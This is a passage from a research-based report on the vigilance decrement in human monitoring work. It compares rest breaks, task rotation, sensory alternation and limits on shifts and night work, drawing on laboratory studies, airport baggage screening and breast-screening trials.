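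A single break can have quite different effects on speed and detection. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, had 521 students watch small ovals that flashed up every 1.2 seconds. The students pressed a key when an oval appeared 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen and did nothing when it appeared 20 millimetres away. This is demanding enough to produce a decrement within minutes. After three and a half minutes, one group rested for about 1.8 minutes and another carried on. These are the results for the group that rested:

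| Measure | Start | Before the break | After the break | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′ (sensitivity) | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.913 | 1.3 |
| Response time | 505 ms | 557 ms | 545 ms | 0.23 |

The starting values are averages over everyone in the experiment, so the shares are approximate. The break more than restored sensitivity but recovered less than a quarter of the lost speed. It also prevented further slowing, since the students who carried on slowed further, to 599 milliseconds. Compared with them, the rested group had avoided or recovered 57 percent of the slowing.

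A break of under two minutes can therefore be enough after a few minutes of hard watching, but it may not be enough after half an hour. In an experiment by McCormack (1958), which Klein and Feltmate describe, responses to signals slowed over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. An interruption after 40 minutes made them faster again, and a longer interruption helped more.

Researchers at the National University of Singapore compared break lengths in 71 people, who listened to a tone every three seconds for three 15-minute blocks. They had to click when a tone became quieter at the very end, which happened in a quarter of the tones. Each person took two breaks between blocks, each a different length (1, 5 or 10 minutes). Response times fell from about 501 to 448 milliseconds after the first break and from 498 to 459 after the second. The 10-minute break improved response times more than the 1-minute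 or 5-minute break, and the two shorter breaks did not differ reliably.

The hit rate, however, was about 4 percentage points lower in the second block than in the first, and about 7 points lower in the third, even though everyone had rested twice by then. The length of the break made no difference to this decline. Everyone took breaks, so the hit rate might have fallen further without them, but the breaks did not keep it level the way they had for the Army trainees.

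The two groups rested differently, which may explain part of the contrast. The trainees left their booths, while the listeners in Singapore stayed in place and looked at a cross on the screen. The listeners also had to click about five times a minute, so hand fatigue may have caused some of their decline.

A ten-minute break has the best support for restoring detection after half an hour of watching. Bergum and Lehr suspected that shorter breaks would work equally well, and Chavaillaz and colleagues found no difference between 5 and 10 minutes in simulated baggage screening. An employer therefore has good reason to try five minutes. There is little reason to go far beyond ten minutes. Schumann and colleagues describe restart costs, in which people disengage from the task during a long break and need time to get back into it. Lisper and Eriksson (1980) found that drivers on an all-day task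 did no better after an hour's rest than after 15 minutes.

Lunch is a poor substitute for a recovery break. Schumann and colleagues report that performance usually dips after a midday meal, especially one heavy in calories or carbohydrates. The time of day may cause part of the dip, since people who have not eaten often show a smaller one. A manager who counts lunch as a rest break should at least check the hit rate in the next session.

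### How quickly the gain fades

In the Singapore experiment, people slowed down again soon after they returned to work. The researchers fitted a straight line to each person's response times and calculated when the line reached the level measured just before the break. On average this took 5.7 minutes after a 1-minute break, 7.2 minutes after a 5-minute break and 5.2 minutes after a 10-minute break. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the times varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 14 to 20 minutes.

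Longer breaks improved performance more, but response times then worsened faster. People who gained most from a break also tended to slow down most steeply after it. Part of this link could be an artefact of line-fitting, because a line that starts unusually low has more room to rise, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for the starting point. They suggest that people returning from a long break overestimate how far they have recovered and start at a pace they can't sustain.

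If this is right, a ten-minute rest restores less than it appears to in the first minutes back at work, so a trial that measures performance only right after the break will overstate the benefit. Trials should average the gain over the whole next session, and recording it in five-minute intervals would show how much of it lasts.

These fading times apply to speed in a task with frequent targets. The Army trainees' detection held up for half an hour after each break, although averages over that period could hide an early peak and later decline. Researchers have not measured minute by minute how long a break protects the detection of rare targets.

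### When the break should come

Breaks given only once people are visibly tired come too late. Most of the drop in Teichner's average curve occurs within the first half-hour, so a break after an hour is late.

The table gives a rough comparison of schedules based on that curve. We assume that detection falls at a steady rate by 5 points in the first 15 minutes, then at a slower steady rate by another 5 by minute 35, and then stays level. We also assume that each five-minute break restores detection fully.

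| Break after every | Average loss of detection while working | Time spent resting |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.5 points | 25% |
| 30 minutes | 4.7 points | 14% |
| 60 minutes | 7.3 points | 8% |

Going from hourly to half-hourly breaks recovers 2.6 points and takes an extra 6 percent of working time. Going to quarter-hourly breaks recovers another 2.2 points but takes a further 11 percent. Half-hourly breaks are the better choice unless a miss has very serious consequences. If the gain from a break fades within minutes, all three losses will be larger than the table shows.

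Ross, Russell and Helton (2014) found that a one-minute rest reversed the decrement only when it came early in the task. Boucsein and Thum (1997) studied whole working shifts and found that short breaks were enough near the beginning, but longer ones reduced fatigue more effectively towards the end. A roster could therefore keep work sessions the same length all day and make the later breaks longer.

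Evidence from ordinary workplaces is mostly about other outcomes, such as injuries. Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003), in *Rest breaks and accident risk*, counted injuries at an industrial plant where people worked for about two hours between breaks. The risk rose between breaks, and was about twice as high in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one. Hours worked in the shift can't explain this pattern, because the risk fell again after each break.

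Injuries can have different causes from missed signals, though. They can come from tired muscles or from hurrying to finish a job before the break, and a person at a screen isn't exposed to either in the same way. The study is good evidence that two hours is too long between breaks in physical work. For watchkeeping, it adds some confidence that breaks have effects outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how much they change detection.

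Knowing when a session will end also changes how people work. Bergum and Lehr told one group that their session would last 135 minutes and encouraged them to keep track of the time. A second group had to hand in their watches and did not know how long the session would last. Detections in the informed group rose by 18 percent between the fourth and the last of five equal periods. The informed group had done worse in the middle of the session, so this rise only brought them back to the level of the uninformed group. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly. When detection recovers at the end like this, a manager who compares only the start and end of a session could miss the decline in between.

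### What people do in the break, and who decides

A break restores attention only if people do not have to stay attentive during it. Schumann and colleagues do not count waiting as rest if a person must stay alert. They note that labour law has a similar rule for work breaks, during which employees must neither work nor stand ready to work.

A break of unknown length can easily leave people still keeping watch, because they may have to resume at any moment and must keep checking for the signal to start, which is itself a rare event at an unpredictable time. Helton and Russell argue that such a break is just a long interval between two items of the same watch, and suggest this is one reason some experiments found no benefit from rest. In their own experiments, a message told resting students about every 20 seconds how much time was left. All the resting students saw it, so breaks with a countdown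 have yet to be compared with breaks that end unannounced.

An operator on a rest break should know when it ends, and someone else should handle anything that comes up before then. This takes almost no effort to arrange. An operator who sits back but must still listen for an alarm is on watch, even if the roster lists the time as a break.

The activity during a break seems to matter less. In *The impact of breaks on sustained attention* (Rees, Wiggins and colleagues, 2017), 87 university students controlled simulated trains for two 20-minute periods. Five groups each had a different kind of break between the periods, and all five did better afterwards than a sixth group that had no break. The researchers concluded that any activity would help if it drew attention away from the trains. With about 15 people per group, the study could have ranked the five activities only if their effects differed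 greatly. The simulation also required frequent action, unlike a task that consists of waiting for a rare event.

Schumann and colleagues cite a field experiment that also concluded that having a break matters more than what kind it is. Employers can therefore usually let workers choose what to do on a break. Work that keeps the eyes moving may be an exception. If it tires the eyes, a break away from screens makes sense, though none of these experiments tested that. Whether switching to another task works as well as resting depends on what the two tasks have in common.

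*'I need a break'* (Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2021) compared people who chose how long to rest with people who had to take a break whose length someone else had chosen, which separates the effect of choosing from the effect of length. A third group had no break. Detection declined over time in all three groups, distress rose and engagement fell. People who chose their break length made fewer false alarms and were more cautious about reporting a signal than those who did not.

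Choosing their own breaks seems to have made people more cautious about reporting a target. That could help where false alarms do the most harm, as when each one stops a production line, but it is a disadvantage where misses are worse. A workplace that lets people set their own breaks should track both hits and false alarms. The risk of more misses may be small, since self-chosen breaks did not harm detection in the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues.

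### Breaks and mind wandering

If part of the decrement comes from attention drifting to other things, a good break might be expected to stop the drift. Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, tested this with 45 students. Digits appeared one after another, a little over a second apart, and the students pressed a key for every digit except 3. The rare event, about one digit in seven, was therefore a signal to hold back. Halfway through, 15 of the students watched a three-minute film of landscapes, while 13 carried on without a break. (The remaining students did a different task.)

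Accuracy fell in the group without a break and did not fall significantly in the group that rested, but the direct comparison between the two groups was inconclusive (p = 0.10). The researchers then fitted a drift-diffusion model, which uses accuracy and response times together. The model assumes that a person gathers evidence about each digit until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for pressing the key and one for holding back. The drift rate is how fast the evidence builds up. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, because it sets how much evidence the person needs before deciding.

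For the digit 3, the drift rate fell by 0.60 in the group without a break and by only 0.07 in the group that rested. This difference was statistically significant, and it means the break prevented almost nine-tenths of the loss. Caution did not change in either group. This suggests that rest preserved the students' ability to process the rare digit. In the experiment by Waldfogle and colleagues, by contrast, choosing one's own break changed the criterion.

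Mind wandering increased whether or not the students had rested. The task stopped 34 times to ask them whether they were focused on it, and they answered "off-task" more often as time went on. Rest improved accuracy only in the moments before they answered "on-task". A break may therefore help people concentrate better when they are focused, without keeping them focused more of the time. If lapses in attention cause many of the misses in a job, rest breaks alone will not prevent those misses.

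The experiment was small, and its questions interrupted the students about every 40 seconds, so even the group without a break had frequent pauses of a kind. The effect of rest might be larger in a task that runs without interruption.

### Why breaks made no difference at airports

The Army trainees needed their breaks, but the professional screeners in the 2020 experiment did equally well with or without them. The two results are compatible because the screeners' sensitivity had not fallen, so there was no loss for a break to reverse. This leaves the question of why the trainees declined and the screeners did not.

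A short lapse mattered more in the lamp task, because a failed lamp was noticeable for only a fraction of a second, while an X-ray image stays on the screen. Threats were also far more common than failed lamps. At least one image in eight contained a threat, while at most one lamp in 600 failed.

Pace probably matters as well. The lamps lit four times a second regardless of what the trainee was doing, whereas the screeners decided when they had finished with an image and could pause for a second or two when they needed to. Jenkins's results suggest that frequent short pauses can provide much of the benefit of a proper break, so a person who already takes them has less to gain from a scheduled one. The decline in hits that Buser and colleagues found at busy times fits this explanation, since a fast flow of bags leaves fewer chances to pause.

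Motivation may be just as important. The trainees had no stake in how well they watched the lamps, and their instructions described the job as simple and rather tedious. In another of Bergum and Lehr's experiments, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each trainee about four times in 135 minutes and pointed out missed signals. The trainees who were visited made just over a third as many errors as those left alone, although their detection still declined somewhat.

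A final Army experiment combined supervision, rest and working in pairs over 150 minutes. Detection stayed high under every combination, and rest added little to the effect of supervised pairs. However, the members of each pair rested at different times, leaving one person to watch alone, which may have hidden some of the benefit of rest. Professional screeners do this work for a living, and researchers were recording their results, so they had more in common with the supervised trainees than with those left alone in a booth.

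At other sites, breaks are most likely to raise detection when targets vanish quickly, a machine sets the pace and nobody checks the results. A site that already measures hits with planted items can check whether the hit rate is lower late in a session than early on. If it is, 10 minutes' rest after 30 minutes of work is a reasonable first schedule, with 5 minutes' rest as the alternative to test against it. If the hit rate does not fall, longer or more frequent breaks are unlikely to improve it, though they may still be worth having if they reduce distress.

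## Rotating people to another task instead of resting them

Resting for ten minutes after every half-hour of watching takes up a quarter of each person's working time. Task rotation could lose far less of that time, because the person spends the gap on other work that someone has to do anyway. In most experiments, changing tasks was better than continuing the watch. It generally helped people less than rest did in telling targets from harmless items, and how much it helped depended on the new task.

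### Switching for a few seconds

The most hopeful claim is that a few seconds on something else are enough to counter the decrement. Ariga and Lleras (2011), in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, proposed that performance falls because the goal of the task fades from the mind, much as people stop noticing the feel of their clothes, which they called goal habituation. If they are right, briefly dropping the goal and then resuming it should keep it active.

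*Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find*, a University of Illinois press release, describes a test of brief diversions in which 84 people in four groups did a repetitive computer task for 50 minutes. Two groups memorised four digits beforehand and were told to respond if one appeared during the task, but digits appeared for only one of these groups, twice. A third group saw the digits but was told to ignore them, and the fourth simply did the task. Performance dropped in every group except the one that responded to digits. Memorising or seeing the digits alone cannot explain the difference, because the groups that did only one of these still declined.

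The effect did not appear in a much larger experiment. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, gave 498 people a visual vigilance task, some with brief task switches and some without. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed equally in all groups, and the groups reported the same workload and amount of off-task thought. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference", favoured no difference, so the experiment provides evidence against an effect.

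The larger study deserves more weight because Ariga and Lleras had only about 21 people in each group, few enough that one group's performance could have stayed level by luck. Ross, Russell and Helton (2014) then studied both rest breaks and goal switches, and Helton and Russell later cited the 2014 study as evidence that rest improves vigilance. An employer should not expect an occasional pop-up question to replace a break.

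### Rest compared with other tasks

Rotation at work lasts much longer than a glance at a digit. In 2015 Helton and Russell tested 1.76-minute switches to another task, using the vigilance task in which students pressed a key for ovals slightly farther from the centre of the screen than the rest.

In their first experiment, 266 students watched the ovals for 1.76 minutes before the interruption and for about 53 seconds after it. During the interruption, some rested, some carried on with the ovals, and some watched for an occasional O in a stream of Ds and backwards Ds. A′ rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after rest. It fell from 0.910 to 0.886 after the letter task, almost the same drop as among those who carried on (0.908 to 0.883). Responses slowed by 33 milliseconds after the letter task, less than for those who carried on (70) but more than for those who rested (18).

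The second experiment, with 521 students, doubled the periods of watching and added two memory tasks. In the verbal one, students saw four capital letters for less than half a second and then judged whether a lower-case letter named one of them. In the spatial one, they saw three dots and then judged whether a circle marked the place of one. A′ averaged 0.900 across all groups at the start, which gives these approximate restored shares:

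| Activity during the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Restored share | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 1.3 | 12 ms faster |
| Verbal memory | 0.859 | 0.882 | 0.6 | 4 ms slower |
| Letter watch | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.1 | 25 ms slower |
| Spatial memory | 0.863 | 0.853 | −0.3 | 18 ms slower |
| None (ovals throughout) | 0.874 | 0.831 | −1.7 | 41 ms slower |

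Only rest produced a clear rise in A′, of 0.053 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.034 to 0.072. The interval for verbal memory, −0.001 to 0.049, just includes no change. (The article's t values for the rest group appear to be swapped between A′ and response time, but the differences and intervals agree with each other.)

The restored share understates the benefit of the other tasks, because students who carried on with the ovals kept getting worse. Students who rested scored 0.096 higher on A′ than that group. The verbal memory task gave 70 percent of this benefit, the letter watch 49 percent and the spatial memory task 33 percent. For response times, the figures were 71, 30 and 43 percent. Students therefore did better after any change of task than after carrying on, though not as well as after rest. The ranking of the three tasks is less certain, because the letter watch and the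 spatial task rank in a different order on the two measures. Chance could explain even the gap between verbal memory and rest on either measure alone.

Helton and Russell had predicted the ranking from resource theory, which holds that watching drains a limited pool of attention. They expected rest to come first, then verbal memory, then the letter watch and spatial memory in either order, and no interruption last. Only two of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction, and both measures produced one of them. The match is weaker support for the theory than those odds suggest, because someone who assumed only that rest would come first and no interruption last would have had a one-in-three chance of also placing verbal memory second.

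The finding that rest helped most is a better argument against the view that watchers decline from boredom. Helton and Russell point out that it is hard to see why looking at a countdown during a rest should be more stimulating than doing a memory task. They also concede that their tasks may have differed in total effort as well as in kind. The verbal task may have helped because it was easier, in which case its lack of overlap with the ovals task mattered less.

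All this happened within about seven minutes. The shares show that the type of task can matter, but they aren't enough to predict what ten minutes of other work will restore after half an hour at a screen.

### When a demanding task helps

Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, found more benefit from switching to a hard task than resource theory would suggest. People did a vigilance task that required judging positions by eye. In the middle, some rested, some carried on, and some did a different task that also relied on visual and spatial judgement. Both the rest and the new task reduced the slowing of responses. A separate group rated the new task as more demanding than the vigilance task in every respect, including effort and frustration, but found the vigilance task more boring, and their minds wandered more during it.

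This is compatible with Helton and Russell's results. Their spatial task left people slower than before, but by only 18 milliseconds, compared with 41 for the group that carried on. Both studies therefore found that even an overlapping task protects some speed. They explain this differently, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the decrement as unsettled after more than 75 years of work.

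For an employer concerned about missed targets, the result from Ralph and colleagues is less encouraging. The three groups detected targets equally well, so neither rest nor the new task improved detection. Among people who rested, those who sped up most tended to lose hits (r = 0.27, p = 0.05), according to a footnote in the paper, so some of the speed gained from rest may have come from less careful responding. The correlation was weaker after the new task (r = 0.17), but with just over 50 people in each group, the two correlations are not clearly different.

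Chen and colleagues found that changing tasks can preserve accuracy in a different way from rest. In their experiment, 17 students interrupted the digit task for three minutes to do the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Their accuracy fell less than that of students who had no break (p = 0.042). But the drift rate for the rare digit still fell by 0.43 among the students who switched tasks, closer to the loss without a break (0.60) than after rest (0.07).

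The students who switched seem to have made up for weaker evidence by collecting more of it before deciding. The distance between their decision boundaries grew, although the comparison with the group that had no break was inconclusive (p = 0.10). If rotation works this way, it suits jobs in which people can take longer over a doubtful item. It may do less for people watching a fast display, where the evidence disappears before they can gather enough.

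### Alternating between listening and looking

A less drastic form of rotation keeps people on watch but changes the sense they use. Gruber (1963), in *Sensory Alternation and Performance in a Vigilance Task*, tested this with eight high-school students over two-hour watches. The students waited for a line on a screen or a tone in their headphones to cut out for a tenth of a second. Both were barely detectable against background noise, and the interruptions came at irregular times, 20 an hour. Each student did four watches on different days, earning a bonus for every detection and paying a fine for every miss or false alarm.

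| Watch | Signals detected | False alarms, all eight students |
|---|---|---|
| Tone only | 67.2% | 78 |
| Line only | 70.9% | 51 |
| Tone and line in turn, 30 minutes each | 84.4% | 39 |
| Tone and line together | 81.9% | 12 |

Detection tended to fall during the single-sense watches but rose when students alternated between senses. False alarms did not rise, so the improvement did not come from students simply reporting more often. Five of the eight students did better when alternating than with either sense alone, two did as well as with their better sense, and one did worse. Even with alternation, response times rose from 0.70 to 0.78 seconds over the two hours.

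Sending the signal to both senses at once worked about as well as alternation and produced far fewer false alarms. Where equipment allows it, adding a sound to a visual signal may therefore be simpler than rotating people. Gruber did not include a rest condition, so the experiment cannot show whether alternation works as well as a break.

Alternating between senses also did not lessen the decrement in a later experiment, reported in *Sensory alternation and vigilance performance* (Galinsky, Warm and colleagues, 1990). People monitored for slightly shortened flashes of light or bursts of noise for 50 minutes, at 5 or 40 events a minute. Alternation did remove the usual effect of event rate.

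The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Gruber's students had to notice a faint gap, which depends heavily on sight or hearing. People in the later experiment had to compare each duration with one held in memory, and that comparison was the same whichever sense they used. If the comparison is what tires people, switching senses does not relieve them. The favourable study had only eight students, so alternation is worth a trial but is not a dependable substitute for rest.

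### Choosing the second task

These experiments support a rule of thumb: the second task should share little with the first, and it should not be another watch.

Studies in which people held something in memory while they watched also support the first half. Helton and Russell describe an experiment by Caggiano and Parasuraman (2004) in which a visual and spatial watch produced a decrement when people also had to remember locations, but not when they had to remember verbal material. In Helton and Russell's own earlier work, either kind of memory load made the decrement worse, and a spatial load did extra harm to a spatial watch. An unrelated task is therefore better than a related one, but it still uses some of the mental resources the watch needs. The experiment by Ralph and colleagues counts against the rule, because an overlapping task protected response times. Low overlap is best treated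 as a reason to prefer one task over another when both are available.

The evidence for the second half of the rule comes mainly from the letter watch, which did not improve sensitivity in one experiment and improved it very little in the other. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* helps explain what makes a task a watch. People monitored a display in blocks of 110 seconds. When each block had 16 targets, misses fell over time from 29 percent to about 17 percent. When each block had two targets, misses rose from 40 percent to as many as 76 percent, though so few targets make the figure for any single block unreliable. The experiment did not test rotation, but it suggests that a second task should give people something to act on every few seconds, because misses rose when targets appeared only about once a minute.

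The table applies the rule to an airport screener who has just finished a session of X-ray review. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Second task | Shared with X-ray review | Another watch? | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patting down passengers | Little | No, there is constant action | Good |
| Searching bags by hand | The same threats, but found largely by touch | No, there is constant action | Good |
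| Checking passports | Comparing pictures by eye | Partly, because forgeries are rare | Doubtful |
| Watching security cameras | Visual search of a screen | Yes | Poor |
| Reviewing X-rays of hold baggage | Nearly everything | Yes | Very poor |

Another advantage of bag search is that the searcher finds out what a suspicious image really showed. This feedback may counter the growing caution of people who rarely see a target.

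### Rotation in practice and what it costs

Airports already rotate staff between tasks. The European rule accepts ten minutes of hand searches in place of rest. Right Attitudes' blog post *Mix it Up; or, How to Beat Vigilance Decrement* (2020) reports that American officers train for X-ray review, bag search, document checks and pat-downs and move between them. But the two airport field studies of time on task did not compare breaks spent resting with breaks spent on other work. The evidence that rest is better comes from laboratory studies and from interruptions of a few minutes.

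The saving in staff can be large. Suppose a checkpoint has three X-ray screens and one search table, and people spend 30 minutes at a screen followed by 10 minutes away from it. If they rest for those 10 minutes, the checkpoint needs four people for the screens and a fifth to search bags full time. If they search bags instead, four people can cover everything. Five people could also follow a 50-minute cycle of 30 minutes at a screen, 10 at the table and 10 resting. That takes the same number of staff as the first roster but gives screeners 20 minutes away from the screen instead of 10.

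Rotation has drawbacks to weigh against this saving. People tend to be slower and make more mistakes just after they change tasks, so they may perform worse in the first minutes of a session than once they have settled in. Handovers also take time. A two-minute handover uses a tenth of a 20-minute session, but only a twentieth of a 40-minute one. The handover can be short where each item is checked separately, as with bags on a belt. It takes much longer for a radar operator, who must explain which contacts are already under observation and which still look doubtful. Both people should stay at the screen until the explanation is finished, because otherwise the post is unwatched at a predictable time.

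Rotating everyone through every post also gives a site's weakest screeners as much time at the X-ray as its best. In the 18-week airport trial, the gap in hit rate between strong and weak screeners was larger than most of the declines that rotation is meant to prevent. A site may do better to rotate the X-ray post only among people who have passed a detection test, and to keep the others at the remaining posts.

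If the second task restores only part of the loss, sessions have to be shorter to keep the average loss the same. On the curve used earlier to compare break schedules, the average loss in 30-minute sessions is 4.7 points if every gap restores detection fully. If each gap restores only 0.6 of the loss, as verbal memory did for A′, and people continue along the curve from their partly recovered level, the average loss settles at 7.8 points. Sessions would have to shrink to about 13 minutes to bring it back to 4.7. The 0.6 comes from a watch of only a few minutes, so this calculation illustrates the size of the problem but isn't a sound basis for a roster.

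A site can test rotation against rest by randomly assigning each gap to rest or the second task, then comparing hit rates on planted items in the sessions that follow. Detecting a difference between hit rates of 94 and 90 percent with 80 percent probability requires about 720 planted items after each kind of gap. At eight images a minute, with one planted item in 45, that is roughly 200 sessions of 20 minutes for each kind. The comparison should include false alarms and decision times, since people may maintain their hit rate after a change of task by working more slowly or flagging more harmless items. Until a site has these results, a roster that includes both other work and rest is safer than one that relies on rotation alone.

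## Limiting the shift, the night and the daily volume

Rest breaks and task rotation counter a decline in detection that builds up over minutes. Detection can also suffer when a person has slept too little, works when the body is ready for sleep, or has already worked many hours that day or week. A ten-minute break may do little about these causes, so employers and regulators also limit the length and timing of shifts, or the number of items one person may judge in a day.

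### Sleep, time of day and hours worked

During a night shift, the effects of lost sleep, the late hour and accumulated work all grow together. In *Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance*, Narciso, Barela and colleagues (2016) tested 20 sleep-laboratory technicians before and after a 12-hour night shift, using the ten-minute key-press task common in studies of sleep loss. Lapses of attention rose by 425 percent, while average responses slowed by only 13 percent. Because the comparison doesn't separate the three effects, it doesn't show whether an employer should shorten the shift, move it to another hour or make sure that people sleep beforehand.

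*The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day* varied these three factors separately in simulated driving. Drivers spent more time outside a defined safe zone as their sleep loss grew, and more around 9 am than around 5 pm. Time on task did not significantly affect this measure. However, steering differs from detecting rare targets, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which sleep loss made the vigilance decrement steeper, so tired people may need shorter sessions than rested people.

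Attention follows a daily rhythm even in people who sleep normally. *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* (Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, 2024) summarises the laboratory findings. Attention is low for the first three hours after a person's usual waking time, peaks in hours four to seven, dips in hours eight and nine, and peaks again until about hour 15, after which it drops quickly. For someone who usually wakes at 6 am, these peaks run from about 9 am to 1 pm and from 3 pm to 9 pm.

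The circadian rhythm depends on when a person usually wakes, so a new roster doesn't change it immediately. *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment* found that people had three times as many lapses on their first night shift as in the daytime, and even their fastest responses were slower. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite studies in which performance recovered over several consecutive night shifts. Single night shifts scattered through a roster don't let people adapt this way.

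Short sleep affects trained people less consistently than a full night without sleep. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, describes infantrymen who stayed as vigilant in a shooting task after six nights with only four hours available for sleep. Experienced refinery operators ran a simulated distillation plant normally after about three and a half hours' sleep. But US marines did worse on a visual vigilance task after one short night, and another study found poorer performance in a flight simulator. The nine studies of monotonous tasks had only 117 participants in total, so those that found no decline are weak evidence that short sleep is safe.

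A workplace can partly separate the effects of time worked and time of day by staggering its starting times. At 10 am, a person who started at 6 am has worked three hours longer than one who started at 9 am. The early starter has probably also slept less, so the employer needs to ask both workers when they woke and how long they slept. If everyone starts at the same time, the employer cannot tell from hit rates which cause is responsible, however much data it collects.

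### Screening bags at night

In *Effects of night work, sleep loss and time on task*, Basner and colleagues (2008) tested detection directly by having 24 volunteers with no screening experience search simulated X-ray images of luggage every two hours over five days. Each test had 200 bags, a quarter of which contained a gun or knife. The schedule included 35 hours without sleep, covering a night of work and the following workday.

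During the night, false alarms rose and sensitivity (A′) fell. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that the volunteers responded faster but did not miss more weapons than during a regular shift. On the day after the sleepless night, both A′ and the hit rate fell. The P values for these changes, all 0.008 or lower, make chance an unlikely explanation but do not measure the size of the changes.

An employer monitoring a night shift therefore needs to count false alarms as well as hits on planted items, because one who counted only hits would have noticed nothing until the next day.

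The experiment also helps to separate the effects of night work from those of time on task. Within a test, the volunteers' criterion and speed changed, but their sensitivity (A′) did not. Their accuracy fell at night even though they screened only one set of bags every two hours and so already had breaks from screening. More frequent breaks would probably not have prevented that loss.

Riz à Porta and colleagues looked for the same effect among 1,437 professional screeners at a European airport, using data on 82,251 planted items and almost four million ordinary bags. They compared shifts starting between midnight and 3 am, between 3 and 6 am, and between 6 and 8 am. The hit rate did not differ significantly, but false alarms were slightly more frequent on shifts starting before 6 am. Screeners' speed followed the daily rhythm known from laboratory studies.

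The field study's results on hits are reassuring, but its screeners were probably much less tired than Basner's volunteers. The researchers assumed that people woke about two hours before a shift, so someone who started at 2 am had probably slept that evening. Screeners often worked up to three similar shifts in a row, after which national rules required 48 hours off. They also spent only about 20 minutes at a time on X-ray images before moving to another position. The comparison group started as early as 6 am and may have been short of sleep too, which would make the night shifts look better than they were.

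These results support limiting time awake more strongly than banning night work. A roster that lets people sleep before a night shift may preserve the hit rate, though with some extra false alarms. Keeping someone at work through the day after a sleepless night is much riskier, because that is when Basner's volunteers began to miss more weapons.

### Reading mammograms in long batches

Breast screening provides much larger tests of accumulated work. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work in batches, each usually covering all the women imaged on one machine in a day. If readers miss more cancers towards the end of a batch, having the second reader go through it backwards should help, because each woman would then have at least one reader still fresh.

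*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read by the two readers in either the same order or opposite orders.

| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
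| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for cancers rules out a gain of more than about 4 per 10,000 women. About 13 percent of the women assigned to opposite orders did not have their images read as planned, which could have diluted a benefit. In most centres the second reader could also see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that concealed it.

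The median batch had mammograms from only 35 women, and a batch of 40 takes about 20 to 30 minutes to read, so the trial mainly tested short sessions. But readers often go through several batches without stopping. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's time stamps to follow readers through up to 200 women's mammograms after a break of at least 20 minutes. Reading 200 takes most readers more than two hours.

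| Women read since the last break | Recalled for further tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Recalls and reading time fell, while the share of women in whom the reader found cancer did not change significantly. Half of the fall in reading time came within the first 20 women, and nearly half of the fall in recalls within the first 40. In the 2016 analysis, a single reader's recalls fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent over 40 women, without a significant change in cancers found. The later recall rates start lower, perhaps because they leave out the first woman after each break and adjust for age and earlier screening.

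The readers recalled fewer women but found about as many cancers, so they raised fewer false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the recall rate after 200 women would produce 28,400 fewer recalls a year than the rate at the start. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that as readers go through more cases, they demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman and also end their search sooner. The researchers found no matching fall in d′. The readers apparently recalled so many women with faint signs of cancer at first that they missed few additional cancers when their criterion became stricter.

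Even a data set this large does not rule out a modest loss of detection. The odds ratio for finding a cancer was 0.998 for every five additional women, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, the odds ratio compounds to about 0.92, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.03. If a reader finds 8 cancers per thousand women at the start of a session, the best estimate after 200 women is 7.4 per thousand, and anything from 6.3 to 8.3 is consistent with the data.

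A Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, did find a small loss in cancer detection. According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, cancers found fell by 0.2 per thousand women, or 5 percent, over the first 100 women in a batch, while false-positive recalls fell by 19 percent. The English confidence interval includes a drop in detection of this size. The Norwegian study did not count cancers that readers had missed, and it could not rule out that radiologists set difficult cases aside for later.

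The English researchers guarded better against such problems. Some readers went through the cases in reverse, so different women came first for each reader, yet recalls and reading time fell in either order. Both also fell in sessions of every length, so the pattern did not come from mixing fast readers who take few breaks with slow ones who take many. But readers chose when to stop, which could hide fatigue, as it could in the 18-week airport trial.

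Breaks partly reversed the fall in recalls. Readers initially recalled 5 percent of women after at least eight hours away, compared with 4.7 percent after breaks of 20 minutes or more. The 4.7 percent figure includes overnight breaks, so shorter breaks alone must have raised the recall rate less. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one centre, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. For these readers, an extra break mainly increases false alarms.

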